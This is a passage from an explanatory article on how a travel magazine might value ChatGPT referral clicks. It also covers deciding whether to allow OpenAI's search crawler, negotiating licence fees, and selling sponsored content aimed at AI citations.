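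Shetty said that broad criticism ignored the progress OpenAI had made with publishers. OpenAI has deals with The Guardian, the Financial Times, The Washington Post and others. Most publishers at the congress had no deal. Shetty explained that OpenAI had started with a few trusted names in countries where many people use ChatGPT. The Layover might not get an offer even if its figures were excellent.

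### What 1,000 clicks are worth

Suppose Business Hub reports 1,000 clicks for The Layover in 28 days. The magazine can estimate their value from a few assumptions, which it should replace with its own figures where it has them.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 80% of clicks become visits | 800 visits |
| Page views | 2 per visit | 1,600 page views |
| Advertising | $20 per 1,000 page views | $32 |
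| New subscribers | 1 per 1,000 visits | 0.8 subscribers |
| Subscriptions | $60 profit from each | $48 |
| **Total** | | **$80** |

That is 8 cents a click, or $1,040 over a year of 13 such periods. The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others fixed.

| Assumption | Low estimate | Total | High estimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks that become visits | 60% | $60 | 100% | $100 |
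| Page views per visit | 1.2 | $67 | 4.7 | $123 |
| Ad revenue per 1,000 page views | $5 | $56 | $40 | $112 |
| Profit per subscriber | $30 | $56 | $150 | $152 |
| New subscribers per 1,000 visits | 0.1 | $37 | 10 | $512 |

The subscription rate matters most because it is the hardest to guess. Someone checking whether a suitcase will fit under a seat may never return. But if Shetty's partners are right about the quality of visitors from ChatGPT, the rate could be several times higher than for other readers.

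The Layover could measure the rate, but it would take a long time. In a year it would get about 10,400 visits from these clicks and, at one subscription per 1,000 visits, about ten new subscribers. With so few, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.8 per 1,000.

For a magazine without subscriptions, the clicks would be worth only the $32 from ads. Doubling either the page views per visit or the ad revenue per page view would double that amount.

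The high estimate of 4.7 page views is Similarweb's average for desktop visits from ChatGPT after the May change, including visits to shops, where people tend to look at several products. Chartbeat's figure of 4.8 for news sites is the number of page views each article gets from AI services, not the number of pages one reader opens, so it doesn't belong in this calculation.

The $80 also isn't all extra income. If a quarter of these readers would otherwise have found the magazine through Google, the gain is only $60. But the $80 leaves out income from later visits that analytics can't trace to ChatGPT.

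A bigger omission is the people who used to visit from Google and now read ChatGPT's answer without clicking. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Access Tied To 9% Drop In Traditional Search*, reported on research into this shift. If The Layover had 50,000 Google visits in the same 28 days and lost 2% of them this way, that would be 1,000 visits, more than the 800 it gained. The Hub's click total could rise every month while the magazine's total readership fell.

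### Deciding whether to let the crawler in

The Hub's numbers are most useful for deciding whether to allow OAI-SearchBot. According to Digiday's *Media Briefing*, 56.4% of news publishers block at least one AI crawler. Shetty suggested that unsure publishers allow the search crawler for a trial period.

A publisher that has been blocking the crawler will probably start with few clicks, so the effect of a trial that allows it will be easier to see. A rise from five clicks to 60 in 28 days is too large to be chance. But at 8 cents each, the extra 55 clicks would be worth only $4.40, so the publisher might reasonably decide that it has more to gain by blocking the crawler until OpenAI pays for its articles.

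The Layover can't tell from its click total how many readers it would keep by blocking ChatGPT's crawler. If it blocks the crawler, ChatGPT can answer from another magazine's suitcase reviews, and the reader still has no reason to search Google. One magazine may therefore gain by allowing the crawler even if all magazines would be better off if they all blocked it. Blocking makes more sense for exclusive reporting, which ChatGPT can't easily replace.

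### Negotiating a licence

If the Hub's terms allow it, a publisher can use low click totals to argue for payment. Shetty's remark about traffic also supports that argument. If visits aren't the core value, OpenAI should explain what else an unlicensed publisher gets.

The appearance counts in the confidential report are an example of a better figure to negotiate with. At 8 cents each, the top page's 4,400 clicks would be worth $352. A licence paying 68 cents per 1,000 appearances would have brought in the same amount from the page's 518,000 appearances. At $2 per 1,000, a tenth of The Layover's assumed ad rate, the publisher would have received $1,036 for that page.

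The Layover can't do this calculation with the Hub, which has no figures for individual articles. SPUR, a coalition of publishers, is developing a standard for tracking how AI systems retrieve, cite and display articles, partly so that licence fees can be based on use.

Payment by use also has a risk, because a fee based only on citations would shrink in a drop like the ones Crowe described. A guaranteed minimum would protect publishers from changes to ChatGPT that they can't predict or control.

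### Selling visibility to advertisers

Some publishers have started selling their prominence in AI answers. Axios, Forbes, Future, Time and The Washington Post are developing services that promise to help brands appear more often. Brands have a reason to be interested because best-of lists, buying guides and reviews received 46.9% of AI citations to licensed publishers in Press Ranger and OtterlyAI's data.

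The Hub offers weak support for this kind of sale. Harrow might pay The Layover for a sponsored article because it wants ChatGPT to recommend its suitcases. The magazine's mention count doesn't measure whether ChatGPT recommends them. The mention count in Harrow's own Hub account is more relevant, although it could rise for many reasons besides the article.

An earlier edition of Digiday's *Media Briefing* reported that AI citations from Future's sites grew by 28% in three months during a campaign for Samsung. Without figures for similar brands that didn't pay, it is hard to know how much of that growth the campaign caused. Digiday thought such services were unlikely to make up for publishers' lost search traffic, and some agencies have struggled to turn similar tools into steady income.

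Mark Howard, Time's chief operating officer, doesn't trust the competing visibility rankings and shows clients how often AI bots visit the site. Time is in the 98th percentile of nearly 7,000 sites that TollBit monitors. Bot visits are real requests to a publisher's server, but they are a poor measure of how many people see its work. Resoneo found that after ChatGPT fetches a page for one user, it can reuse that copy for another user for up to about half an hour without contacting the site again. In Resoneo's sample, ChatGPT never opened pages to answer free users.

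A fairer offer would be to sell the sponsored article for its human readers, label it clearly, and treat any AI citations as a bonus. If Harrow wants to pay for citations, the two companies could agree on a list of prompts beforehand and compare Harrow's results with those of a similar brand that hasn't bought an article. The Layover shouldn't promise a particular number of citations, since OpenAI can change overnight which sources ChatGPT cites.
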